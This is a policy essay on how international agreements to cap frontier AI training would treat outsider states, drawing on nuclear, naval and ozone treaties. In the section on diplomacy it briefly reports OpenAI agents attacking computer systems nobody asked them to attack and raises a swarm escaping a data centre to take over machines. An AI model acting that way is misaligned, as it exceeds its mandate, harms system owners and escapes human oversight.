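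*NPT@50*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, uses this memo and two related papers to argue that India had decided not to sign the treaty before the superpowers presented their final joint draft. The treaty let China go on building its arsenal, but India had missed the cutoff and could join only by giving up the option of building a bomb. The officials told India's UN delegation not to propose amendments, in case that implied a commitment to sign.

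India tested more than seven years after the cutoff, so moving the date by a year or two would not have brought it into the treaty. India stayed out largely for national security reasons, and the unequal terms mainly gave its diplomats a respectable public argument for doing so. Other governments shared the grievance. US intelligence reported in 1968 that Italy, an American ally, was unhappy with its "second-class status", according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. Italy eventually joined.

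### Ratios for five navies

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 openly set unequal limits on its members' total tonnage of capital ships, the largest warships apart from aircraft carriers. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, according to the treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). Members also promised not to sell or give warships to any foreign navy, which made it harder for newcomers to catch up.

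The treaty combined this ranking with grandfathering. It named the ships that each member could keep, and the three largest navies had to scrap nearly all the others, finished or not. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had opened the conference by proposing to scrap everything under construction. Japan then insisted on an exception for a new battleship, the *Mutsu*. In response, the Americans insisted on completing two more of their own, and the British government told Parliament that it had "no alternative" but to build two as well (Hansard, 1922).

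According to the naval history site Navy General Board, Britain prepared for the bargaining by formally ordering four huge ships a few weeks before the conference, although the Treasury never intended to pay for them. British negotiators could then count them among the ships they were giving up. A government that expected talks on AI could likewise announce data centres it had no plans to finish.

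Japan's limit was 60% of the American one. Its navy had calculated that it needed at least 70% of an opponent's strength to win a war, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War. By 1934 Japan wanted a single upper limit for all navies. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* called it "inadmissible" to let the treaty continue and asked for an end to the ratios. Japan had invited the other powers to join it in giving notice to end the treaty, but none would, so it gave notice alone that December. Under the treaty's terms, one member's notice ended it for all two years later.

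The ranking had lasted almost 15 years. The ratios may not have been decisive, since Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and might have left a fairer treaty too. But fixed shares are hard to sustain when some members are growing faster than others, because each year a rising state has more to gain by leaving. An AI treaty that fixed national shares of computing power would have the same problem, probably much sooner.

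### Baselines and delays

The Montreal Protocol based each country's CFC limits on its own past production and use, so the countries that had used the most could continue to use the most. The original text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), first froze members' production and use at roughly their 1986 levels, then required cuts to 80% of those levels from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998.

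Using 1986 as the baseline would have penalised a country that was in the middle of building new factories. The Protocol let such a country add their output to its 1986 figure under strict conditions:

- The country had started or contracted for the factory before 16 September 1987, the day governments adopted the Protocol.
- Its national legislation had provided for the factory before 1 January 1987.
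- It finished the factory by the end of 1990.
- The extra output did not raise its CFC use above 0.5 kilograms per person a year.

The condition about legislation prevented a rush during the final months of the talks, because a contract signed then would not have been enough.

A looser exception can be stretched much further. China, for example, claimed that an agreement from before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group covered its later reactor sales to Pakistan. An exception that named the reactors and set a date for finishing them would have left much less to argue about.

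The Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay for developing countries applied to those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person. Their later cuts would be measured from their average use in 1995–97, or from 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower. Those years were still in the future when governments signed, so a country could get a larger allowance by using more CFCs. For example, a country of 100 million people might use 5,000 tonnes in 1987 and 20,000 tonnes a year by 1995. After a 50% cut it could still use 10,000 tonnes, twice as much as in 1987.

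The ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person did little to restrain a large country. It allowed China, with about 1.2 billion people, 360,000 tonnes a year, more than the European Community's entire supply of the two main CFCs in 1981. The members' later decision to pay for closing factories probably restrained China more.

The Kyoto Protocol set emission limits only for a list of industrialised states. The listed states produced about two-thirds of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 1990 but well under half by 2012, largely because China's emissions grew quickly. Members could not add a state to the list without its written consent. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, which had given China a later deadline, Kyoto gave it none, so Kyoto's limits covered a smaller share of global emissions each year.

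### A state six months short of the line

Suppose negotiators finish an AI treaty on 1 January. States that have trained a model above some threshold by the cutoff date may keep it, and no other state may ever train one. One state expects to finish its first such model on 1 July and values the model at $50 billion. If it stays outside the treaty and trains the model, members will refuse to trade chips and other goods with it, which will cost it $30 billion. It would still be $20 billion better off than if it joined.

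The state could also try to finish three months early. The rush would cost $10 billion and have a 60% chance of success. If it failed, the state could still stay out of the agreement and train the model later.

| Cutoff date | The state's best choice | Value to the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Stay out, unless members offer more than $20 billion | $20 billion |
| 1 April | Rush to finish early | $28 billion |
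| 1 August | Finish on schedule and join | $50 billion |

With a cutoff of 1 April, rushing is worthwhile if its chance of success is above one in three, and the state might well save the time by skipping safety tests. A cutoff of 1 August removes that state's reason to hurry but gives one to the next state, which might expect to finish in October. With a cutoff of 1 January, nobody can gain by rushing, but the state just below the line has a grievance and needs only six more months to defy the treaty.

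A cutoff date in the past does not prevent a rush if states see the treaty coming. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips to have unmonitored computing power once the ban starts. Negotiators could discourage this by setting the cutoff well before anyone took the talks seriously, but that would leave more states just below the threshold.

How much members must pay for the state's consent also depends on who controls the chips. If the state could buy chips from a supplier outside the treaty, exclusion might cost it only $10 billion, and members would have to offer more than $40 billion to bring it in. If exclusion cost it $60 billion, it would join without payment. Negotiators can therefore secure an unequal cutoff for less money while the treaty's members control the chip supply.

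### Thresholds that have to fall

The table shows how far a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to keep the same capabilities out of reach if algorithmic efficiency improved threefold or tenfold each year.

| Years after signing | Improvement of 3 times a year | Improvement of 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |

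At the faster rate, a month-long training run at the threshold would need only 100 H100s after three years, down from 100,000 at the start. Within about two years, inspectors would be looking for clusters too small for satellites to find. Restrictions on research might slow this decline. Barnett thinks compute thresholds would probably stop working altogether if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

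Every reduction in the threshold also creates a new cutoff date. A training run the size of South Korea's A.X K1, roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would remain legal for about three and a half years at the slower rate and 20 months at the faster one. If owners could keep their existing models, South Korea would keep A.X K1, while a country that planned to train an equally capable model a month after the cutoff could not do so. A treaty that began with equal rules would gradually come to favor the members that had trained their models before the cutoffs.

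Members would also need a quick way to lower the threshold. The Washington treaty scheduled a conference on technical developments eight years after it took effect. In eight years, even a threefold annual improvement in efficiency would cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about 6,600. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's amendment rule, which lets some members veto changes, would be no faster.

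The Montreal Protocol offers a better model. If members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that accounts for at least half of the members' total CFC use can tighten the limits. The new limits bind every member six months after notification. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, they would still improve about threefold in those six months. If an AI treaty similarly required the majority to hold at least half of the members' computing power, the United States could block any change by itself, since it has well over half of the world's AI compute.

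Members could instead schedule the reductions in advance, as the Montreal Protocol did for 1993 and 1998. That would spare them a new negotiation each time, but developers would know when to start their last large training runs before each reduction. Members could discourage such last-minute runs by refusing to grandfather models trained shortly before a reduction.

### Models and chips that already exist

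Barnett's regime would fully grandfather today's models but not large clusters of chips, whose owners could no longer use them as they liked. There is little alternative to grandfathering published weights.

Owners can improve a model after the cutoff. The Washington treaty addressed the same problem with battleships. Members could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each old ship, but with a few exceptions they could not fit larger guns or thicker side armour. An AI treaty would need a similar rule, perhaps one that counts any later training towards the threshold. That rule would not cover better software around the model or running it for longer on each problem, either of which can make an old model more capable.

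The European Union's AI Act grandfathers some models. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but *Article 111* gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models placed on the market before that date. The European Commission's guidelines apply the rules to models that can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The date was public about a year in advance, so a developer could gain two more years to comply by releasing a model slightly early. This incentive was evidently weak, because OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the cutoff.

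The two-year delay is harder to apply to modified models. *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that a modified model gets the extra two years if both it and the original were on the market before the cutoff, and that neither gets them if both came later. Neither case covers a model released before the cutoff and modified after it. For AI systems in high-risk uses, the Act mostly exempts older systems unless their design changes significantly. Because a major safety improvement could end that exemption, owners have a reason not to make one.

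The EU's rules for general-purpose models mostly require developers to document their models and respect copyright, so two more years of delay does limited harm. A treaty on models that could help design a pathogen would have to apply sooner.

### Leaving when an outsider catches up

Members of an agreement may want to leave if a state outside it catches up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a case in which China and all the NATO countries have signed an agreement to cap training compute. Some less capable states remain outside, and no member can switch off another's chips. Finke recommends a term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw earlier, after four months' notice,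 if extraordinary events justified it.

The four-month notice period is based on how quickly an outsider could build a data centre. In Finke's scenario, a state that was far behind buys enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre to house them. The shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but one company completed a frontier data centre in about four. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free to exceed the cap by the time the outsider could start training. By comparison, the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice.

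This works only if members notice the construction immediately. Finke also acknowledges that building times could shrink, especially for the smallest data centres the agreement restricts. If the threshold fell as in the table above, an outsider might eventually need only a hundred chips in an existing building, and even a four-month notice period would be too long.

Finke expects the cap to rise once the world is better prepared, while Barnett's regime requires it to fall. Even an unchanged cap would become looser over time. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a training run at the cap in five years would be equivalent to one using 243 times as much compute today. Finke accepts that a fixed cap would not stop progress, but the same efficiency gains would also let outsiders reach today's frontier with far fewer chips before the five years were up.

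More outsiders would make a withdrawal more likely. Suppose each has a 5% chance of catching up in any year, and a member leaves if any of them does. Over five years, the chance that at least one catches up is 40% with two outsiders and 92% with ten. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI.

A state might still be able to leave legally if the treaty omitted the clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider catching up could qualify. But this applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, and that would be hard to argue in this case.

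A withdrawal clause could also help a member that planned to leave from the start. In 1968 a US State Department analyst noticed that a country could legally come close to building a nuclear weapon while in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then withdraw and build one quickly. Under Finke's agreement, a state could buy 100,000 H100s to run permitted models, give notice, and begin a forbidden training run four months later.

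### Benefits for states that do not train

Members might instead offer an outsider something in return for not training its own models. Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a comparable offer, promising states without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at a price that excluded research and development costs. Indian diplomats called American proposals of this kind "atomic apartheid".

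Sweden had a more practical objection to Article V, which let a nuclear power provide explosions through either an international body or a bilateral deal. It feared that nuclear powers would use bilateral deals to favour some countries over others. According to Husain, it wanted an international body to control the service. A state that gave up training its own models and relied on American ones would face a similar risk, as foreign users of Mythos and Fable discovered in June 2026.

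Finke discusses a joint AI project under international control that would give members a say in how development proceeds. States would have to commit to an unusual degree of cooperation, and the project could become more powerful than any of them. If the restrictions could not end until a particular state joined, that state could keep them in force by staying out.

Even guaranteed access to a shared model would do little to reassure a government that feared a rival's AI, just as an offer of cheap nuclear explosions did nothing to ease India's fear of China.

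## Proposals for a small first agreement on AI and how they treat outsiders

No single offer is likely to satisfy every government, so negotiators have to decide which governments should sign first and how to treat the rest. Five proposals from 2024 to 2026 take different approaches.

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Barnett wrote with Aaron Scher and two colleagues. The United States and China would sign first and govern the agreement together, then bring in as many other states as possible. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary halt to fail because armies want the capabilities it would ban. They rely instead on deterrence, in which neither great power would race for dominance because it would expect the other to sabotage the attempt.

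Two proposals start with democracies. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe suggests that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with other countries, and stop non-members from undercutting either commitment. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes slowing AI development without halting it. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants each leading developer to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

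The fifth proposal is *Toward a global regime for compute governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah, Raymond Koopmanschap and colleagues. It describes a "pause button" for dangerous AI training that uses controls on chips and that middle powers could begin work on without waiting for the United States or China.

| Proposal | Who starts | Main lever on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China | Chip denial, then sanctions, sabotage or force |
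| Hendrycks and colleagues | No signatories; the great powers deter each other | Threat of sabotage; chips withheld from terrorists and pariah states |
| O'Keefe | United States and its allies | Shared benefits, backed by chip denial |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Middle powers | Export controls and technical limits on chips |
| Amodei | AI companies in democracies | Export controls |

### A rich outsider with 100,000 chips

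Suppose a wealthy state has signed no agreement, owns 100,000 H100s and has downloaded a strong open-weight model. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 chips at about $500,000, so the hardware would cost roughly $3 billion, less than the budget of Abu Dhabi's government cloud.

The state could run a few thousand copies of the downloaded model at once. It could also complete a new training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. Satellites could easily spot a site that size, so other governments would probably know about it and would have to decide how to respond.

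### Cutting off chips

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to any state outside the agreement. They would also need permission to sell outsiders other advanced chips, a category that starts at 28 nanometres and so includes many chips unrelated to AI. These restrictions would hurt an outsider's wider economy, but an outsider that already had 100,000 chips would keep them.

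Those chips would wear out, but better algorithms could more than make up for the loss. If a fifth of them failed each year, about 51,000 would be left after three years. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled each year, those remaining chips could do as much work as 1.4 million do today. Chip denial would therefore contain this state only if governments also slowed research on better algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose. Their research ban would bind only members, so the outsider's researchers could continue that work.

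Outsiders might also rent chips abroad. Koopmanschap and Barten found that, of the eight proposals they compared, only the one by Scher and colleagues considered restricting this. That proposal includes the restriction as an optional extra measure. Without it, outsiders could rent monitored chips in member countries for permitted work, which would free their own chips for forbidden training.

Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal would have the most trouble with this state, because its production caps, export controls and chips that need a licence to keep working act mainly on future sales. Koopmanschap and Barten's proposal lists no measure for finding chips outside the system. A coalition of middle powers would also face two much larger outsiders, the United States and China, which have millions of chips between them. The coalition would have some leverage over both if the Netherlands, Japan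 and South Korea joined, since they host important suppliers, but none of the three has shown any wish to use that leverage against the United States.

Licensed chips would be a gentler way to restrain an outsider than sanctions or force. Hendrycks and colleagues describe chips that need regular authorisation from their supplier and stop working without it. If the rich outsider had bought such chips, the supplier could shut them down. But Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop mechanisms that can withstand tampering by a capable state. An outsider also wouldn't let anyone fit them to chips it already owned. A government that saw Anthropic cut off its foreign users in June 2026 might also refuse to buy chips that Washington could switch off.

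### Offers and trade penalties

O'Keefe's offer of shared benefits is worth only as much as the gap between the members' models and those an outsider can get by itself. By most measures, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. A state with a good downloaded model might see little reason to accept regulation in return for access to a slightly better one. If the members stopped publishing strong models, the downloaded model would fall further behind and the offer would become more attractive.

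Scher and colleagues would let member states keep their chips, run existing models on them under inspection, and buy replacement chips. Those terms are reasonable for a government that wants AI mainly for its hospitals and banks, but they offer much less to one that wants its own models because it distrusts foreign suppliers or fears a neighbour.

Trade penalties could make refusal more expensive. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle trade with China to get a mutual slowdown. He adds that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the threat would have to come with acceptable terms. Against a smaller rich state, the same threat would be much stronger if the United States and China made it together, because if only one cut its trade, the other could take the business. An oil exporter,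 though, could threaten its customers in return.

### Sabotage and force

Scher and colleagues are unusually open about using force against outsiders. Members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or in an emergency, a member could sabotage the outsider's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacking member would have to explain its action publicly and stop once the danger had passed, and the other members would promise not to retaliate against it.

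Within an hour, the rich outsider could give members grounds to act. The draft forbids new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, and members would assume that anyone exceeding those limits was trying to build superintelligence. The outsider's cluster could pass the first limit in seven hours and the second in about 40 minutes. Members are supposed to respond proportionately, so they wouldn't have to bomb a state for briefly retraining a downloaded model. But it is hard to say how dangerous the training would have to become before they attacked, and the outsider might reasonably guess that they never would.

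The June 2025 strikes on Iran show that governments will sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme, but Iran was already isolated and hostile to both attackers. A wealthy state with 100,000 advanced chips is more likely to be a trading partner of both great powers, and perhaps an ally of one. If an American company operated the data centre, as Oracle does in Abu Dhabi, the US government could order it to stop the work, which would be easier than using force.

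Hendrycks and colleagues also expect threats of sabotage to work, because data centres are hard to protect. Missiles can destroy data centres above ground, and building one underground can take three to five times as long as building a standard one. Attackers could start with quieter methods, such as corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often.

Their strategy deals mainly with rival superpowers and rogue actors, and the rich outsider is neither. They are content for several responsible states to have powerful models, so they would probably leave this one alone at first. The state's 100,000 chips would hardly give it dominance over rivals with more than a million each. If the state seemed likely to lose control of a model, both superpowers would have a reason to intervene, but each might wait for the other to take the risk. They would also need good intelligence about what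 the state was training, because no treaty would oblige it to let in inspectors.

### When the outsider catches up

Scher and colleagues estimated in their 2025 draft that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Starting with an agreement between two states would therefore give those states a short time to recruit other countries or stop them by other means.

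The draft makes it very hard for a member to respond by leaving, because it would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. Under Finke's agreement, a member could leave after four months and keep its chips. The stricter rule should give Washington and Beijing more confidence in each other. But if an outsider is catching up, they would have little choice but to coerce it or abandon the agreement altogether. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might someday have to weigh that choice.

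Amodei's slowdown would be easier to reverse, since companies would keep their chips and continue training. It would also be easier for an outsider to exploit. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and thinks the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown. Yet many followers are less than a year behind, so those that didn't slow down could catch up in that time.

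Amodei would deal with China by keeping the export controls in place. Anthropic says they have protected the democracies' lead in computing power. The company and Amodei, its chief executive, have a commercial interest in that lead, but the figures on Huawei's output support the claim. The controls would do less to restrain a rich outsider that was friendly to Washington and had bought its chips legally. With about a twelfth of the computing power that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, such an outsider would struggle to overtake the leaders, but it could still reach the level at which they had slowed down to work on safety.

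### Two first, democracies first, or everyone

Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for starting with the United States and China. The two countries have most of the frontier developers and enough influence to bring in nearly everyone else. An agreement is also easier to update when few governments have to approve each change, which matters if its compute thresholds must keep falling.

The United States and China could amend the agreement by themselves, and their amendments would bind every other member. Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its ordinary members a vote on amendments. Any training run above 10²² FLOP, about a week's work for 16 H100s, would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, although the members could exempt safe uses such as medical technology. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be banned outright, a limit that South Korea's A.X K1 would have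 exceeded. South Korea might understandably object to a rule that would have banned its best model and that it had no vote to change.

Chinese leaders have objected to exclusive arrangements for years. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 claimed an equal right for all countries to develop AI and opposed exclusive groups that hold others back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. These statements were mainly a complaint about American export controls. Beijing would find it awkward to repeat them if it accepted one of two permanent seats, but it might accept one anyway, as it accepted a privileged place in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

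Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, argued in Davos in January 2026 that middle powers like Canada must act together, because a country that bargains alone with a great power bargains from weakness. On AI, he said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it wouldn't have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the dominant states and the giant cloud companies. His speech supports the prediction that governments left out of decisions will build their own systems, although he was not discussing a training cap. The many government-backed AI projects that CNAS tracks also support this prediction.

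Most of those projects are far from the frontier, which favours starting with two members. A Canadian or Brazilian grievance doesn't endanger a training cap if neither country can exceed it. Grievances matter more when members need something from the aggrieved country, such as Dutch lithography machines or permission to inspect a Norwegian data centre. To allow for this, Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China add states with particular leverage to the governing council. Adding them would give the agreement more legitimacy, but each would have a veto, which would make the agreement harder to change.

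Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but Beijing would not accept it as a signatory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. So an essential supplier can be bound without signing, at least when it depends as heavily on one great power as Taiwan does.

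Starting with democracies would avoid requiring Washington and Beijing to trust each other immediately, and would let companies test inspection methods in friendly countries. But it would leave out China, the main source of open-weight models and the only country close to having a second chip supply chain. The members of O'Keefe's proposed agreement could set an example for China and terms for it to join, but they couldn't stop the rich outsider from getting its next model from Moonshot or Z.ai.

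The think tank IFP recommends two tracks. The United States and China would develop joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capability and prepare ways to verify them. Meanwhile, countries with national AI institutes would write guidelines on automated AI research and build up their own ability to verify an agreement. This would give middle powers useful work before the great powers agreed on anything. Beijing might also accept an inspector from a third country more readily than an American one.

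### Where diplomacy stands

Some pressure for talks came from the industry. IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare to slow automated AI research through international coordination. In September, leaders of OpenAI and other companies joined Amodei in making new commitments, according to the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

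That month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* had suggested that such a dialogue define urgent safety concerns and find ways to share research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed the incident channel and repeated that Washington should keep its export controls while talking to Beijing.

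These steps resemble the early stages of the path Scher and colleagues lay out. Their second stage begins with secure communication between officials, then adds much more demanding steps. Each government would tell the other every year, in confidence, about its most consequential AI systems and the data centres behind them, and would give notice before large training runs. An incident channel is easier to accept because neither side has to reveal anything until something goes wrong.

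The channel places no obligations on third countries, though they could easily suffer from an incident or cause one. Amodei's call for a slowdown was partly a response to a case in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that a more capable swarm could take over machines across the internet. If such a swarm escaped from the rich outsider's data centre, Washington and Beijing could use the channel to warn each other, but it would not include the state that had to shut the swarm down.

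Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI under human control. Voice of America reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement. Even if both governments keep it, it covers only their own armed forces, and other countries remain free to train and publish whatever models they like.

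The United Nations takes the opposite approach, including nearly every country but imposing almost no obligations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence without telling governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military AI. Even so, the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, while 117 countries voted in favour. Governments that attend the dialogue make no commitments about their chips, training runs or model weights, so the rich outsider could take part in every meeting and still train whatever it wanted.

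## Whether spread can help agreement or make restriction the wrong aim

The proposals for a first agreement mostly treat the spread of AI capability as a threat. Some critics reply that rivals accept limits only once the one that is behind has nearly caught up, so some spread may have to happen before an agreement. Others think governments can't contain a dangerous capability for long and should use the time before it spreads to prepare.

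### A monopoly in 1946

A country far ahead of its rival has little reason to accept limits, because it would give up an advantage and get almost nothing in return. The rival won't accept a freeze either, because a freeze would keep it behind. If the two are roughly equal, each can offer the other the same restraint it asks for. China Books Review's *Before parity* (April 2026) applies this to AI, arguing that if nuclear history is any guide, no credible conversation about control will be possible until China's capabilities are comparable to America's.

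In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. That June its negotiator, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority with a worldwide monopoly on most of atomic energy. Violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no country could veto, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The United States would reduce its own arsenal in stages as controls took effect. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban on the bomb first and measures to enforce it later. Soviet diplomats argued that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

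Ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

The American monopoly probably wasn't the only obstacle. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. After a private talk with a Soviet diplomat, one of Baruch's aides concluded that Moscow would not accept inspectors even if the United States stopped making bombs. The United States wanted the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe.

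### Rough equality in 1972

The Soviet Union turned down President Johnson's proposals for missile talks until late in his term, when its arsenal was growing quickly. The talks began in 1969. By the time they ended, the Soviet Union had about 1,500 land-based long-range missiles and the United States 1,054, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. In May 1972 the two countries agreed to limit themselves to two missile-defence sites each and to freeze their number of offensive missile launchers for five years. The United States accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union, but had more long-range bombers and was fitting its missiles with several warheads each.

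The Soviet buildup was one reason for the deal. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds that the Vietnam War had turned many Americans against military spending and that President Nixon needed a diplomatic success. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, writes that Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted a large missile-defence system because he thought American technology was better. When Congress seemed unlikely to pay for more than two sites, Laird came to favour a treaty that would hold the Soviets to the same number. An American president who expected voters to block new data centres might similarly want a treaty that held China back too.

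Earlier agreements also count against a simple link between equality and success.

| Negotiation | Position of the two superpowers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly | No agreement |
| Partial nuclear test ban, 1963 | United States well ahead | Treaty |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | United States ahead, Soviet Union catching up | Treaty |
| Missile limits, 1972 | Roughly equal | Treaty and five-year freeze |

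The United States signed two of these treaties while it was ahead, but neither threatened its lead. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, told the Senate that the test ban might increase the lead, because American scientists were better at the underground tests that remained legal. Both treaties mainly made it harder for other countries to get the bomb. Equality therefore seems to matter most when a deal would limit the leader's own weapons, though four cases are too few to prove it.

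The spread of nuclear weapons to other countries helped the superpowers agree. China tested a bomb in 1964, and Cameron reports that signs of an Indian programme finally persuaded Washington and Moscow to compromise on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1966. But they compromised because they feared further spread, and they used the treaty to stop it while there were still only five nuclear powers.

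### Two equals or twenty

Equality in AI capability may make an agreement more attractive but harder to keep. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which two countries stop improving their AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. Either could secretly resume, so each needs time to detect cheating and respond. In the example, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, because it could no longer learn as much from the leader's progress. That time shrinks as the follower accumulates chips. About 19 months into the pause, it falls below 6.9 months, and the agreement is no longer worth its monitoring costs.

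If the follower had as much compute as the leader from the start, it could catch up in only 4.4 months, and with the same costs and benefits, the agreement would fail immediately. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the original agreement from 19 months to almost 32. Gan chose the numbers for illustration, but in general, a nearly equal rival can turn a small secret advance into a lead more quickly.

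Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that nuclear rivals could settle for a stalemate because neither could win by building more bombs. But if the first country to build AI with general human-level ability would gain lasting dominance, two equal rivals might race harder, since each would have a real chance of winning. Anthropic argues that an American lead of 12 to 24 months would make it easier to work with Chinese experts on AI safety. A longer lead would give Washington more time to respond to cheating, but it would also give Beijing a reason to refuse any freeze.

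Equality among twenty powers may not help agreement, even if equality between two does. Suppose three countries have a million AI chips each. If two of them cooperate, the third faces twice its own computing power, so equal limits don't make it safe. With twenty such countries, one could face nineteen times its own computing power. Comparing twenty countries' forces would also be harder. American and Soviet negotiators took two and a half years to settle limits on just two arsenals, which differed in makeup.

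The parity argument therefore supports, at most, letting China catch up, and by most measures Chinese models are already less than a year behind. It gives no reason to welcome countries other than the United States and China at the frontier.

### A shared fear of terrorists and criminals

The spread of AI to terrorists and criminals might also give the United States and China a reason to cooperate. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue agree that both countries would suffer from AI-assisted cyberattacks or engineered diseases. Kyle Chan suggests that the two governments share information about people who try to misuse models, including examples of their requests. He also wants common safety guidelines, so that someone whom American models refuse can't switch to a Chinese one. Zheng Lefeng thinks this kind of cooperation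 is easier than most because neither country has to restrain its own AI development.

Governments share an interest in stopping criminals from using AI, but it is not always clear who is a criminal and who is working for a government. In November 2025 Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its models for an espionage campaign. American officials would hesitate to tell Beijing what they knew about such an attack.

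Zheng also calls cooperation between the United States and China necessary but far from sufficient, because malicious users will look for the AI system with the fewest restrictions. As capable models spread, the two countries have more reason to cooperate, but they need more countries to join them.

### Preparing for what will spread

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, accepts that AI could soon help terrorists attack power grids or release new pathogens, and that one attack could be catastrophic. She rejects indefinitely blocking the spread of dangerous models as a way to prevent such attacks, because any given level of capability gets cheaper to reach over time. She compares the problem to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because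 ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

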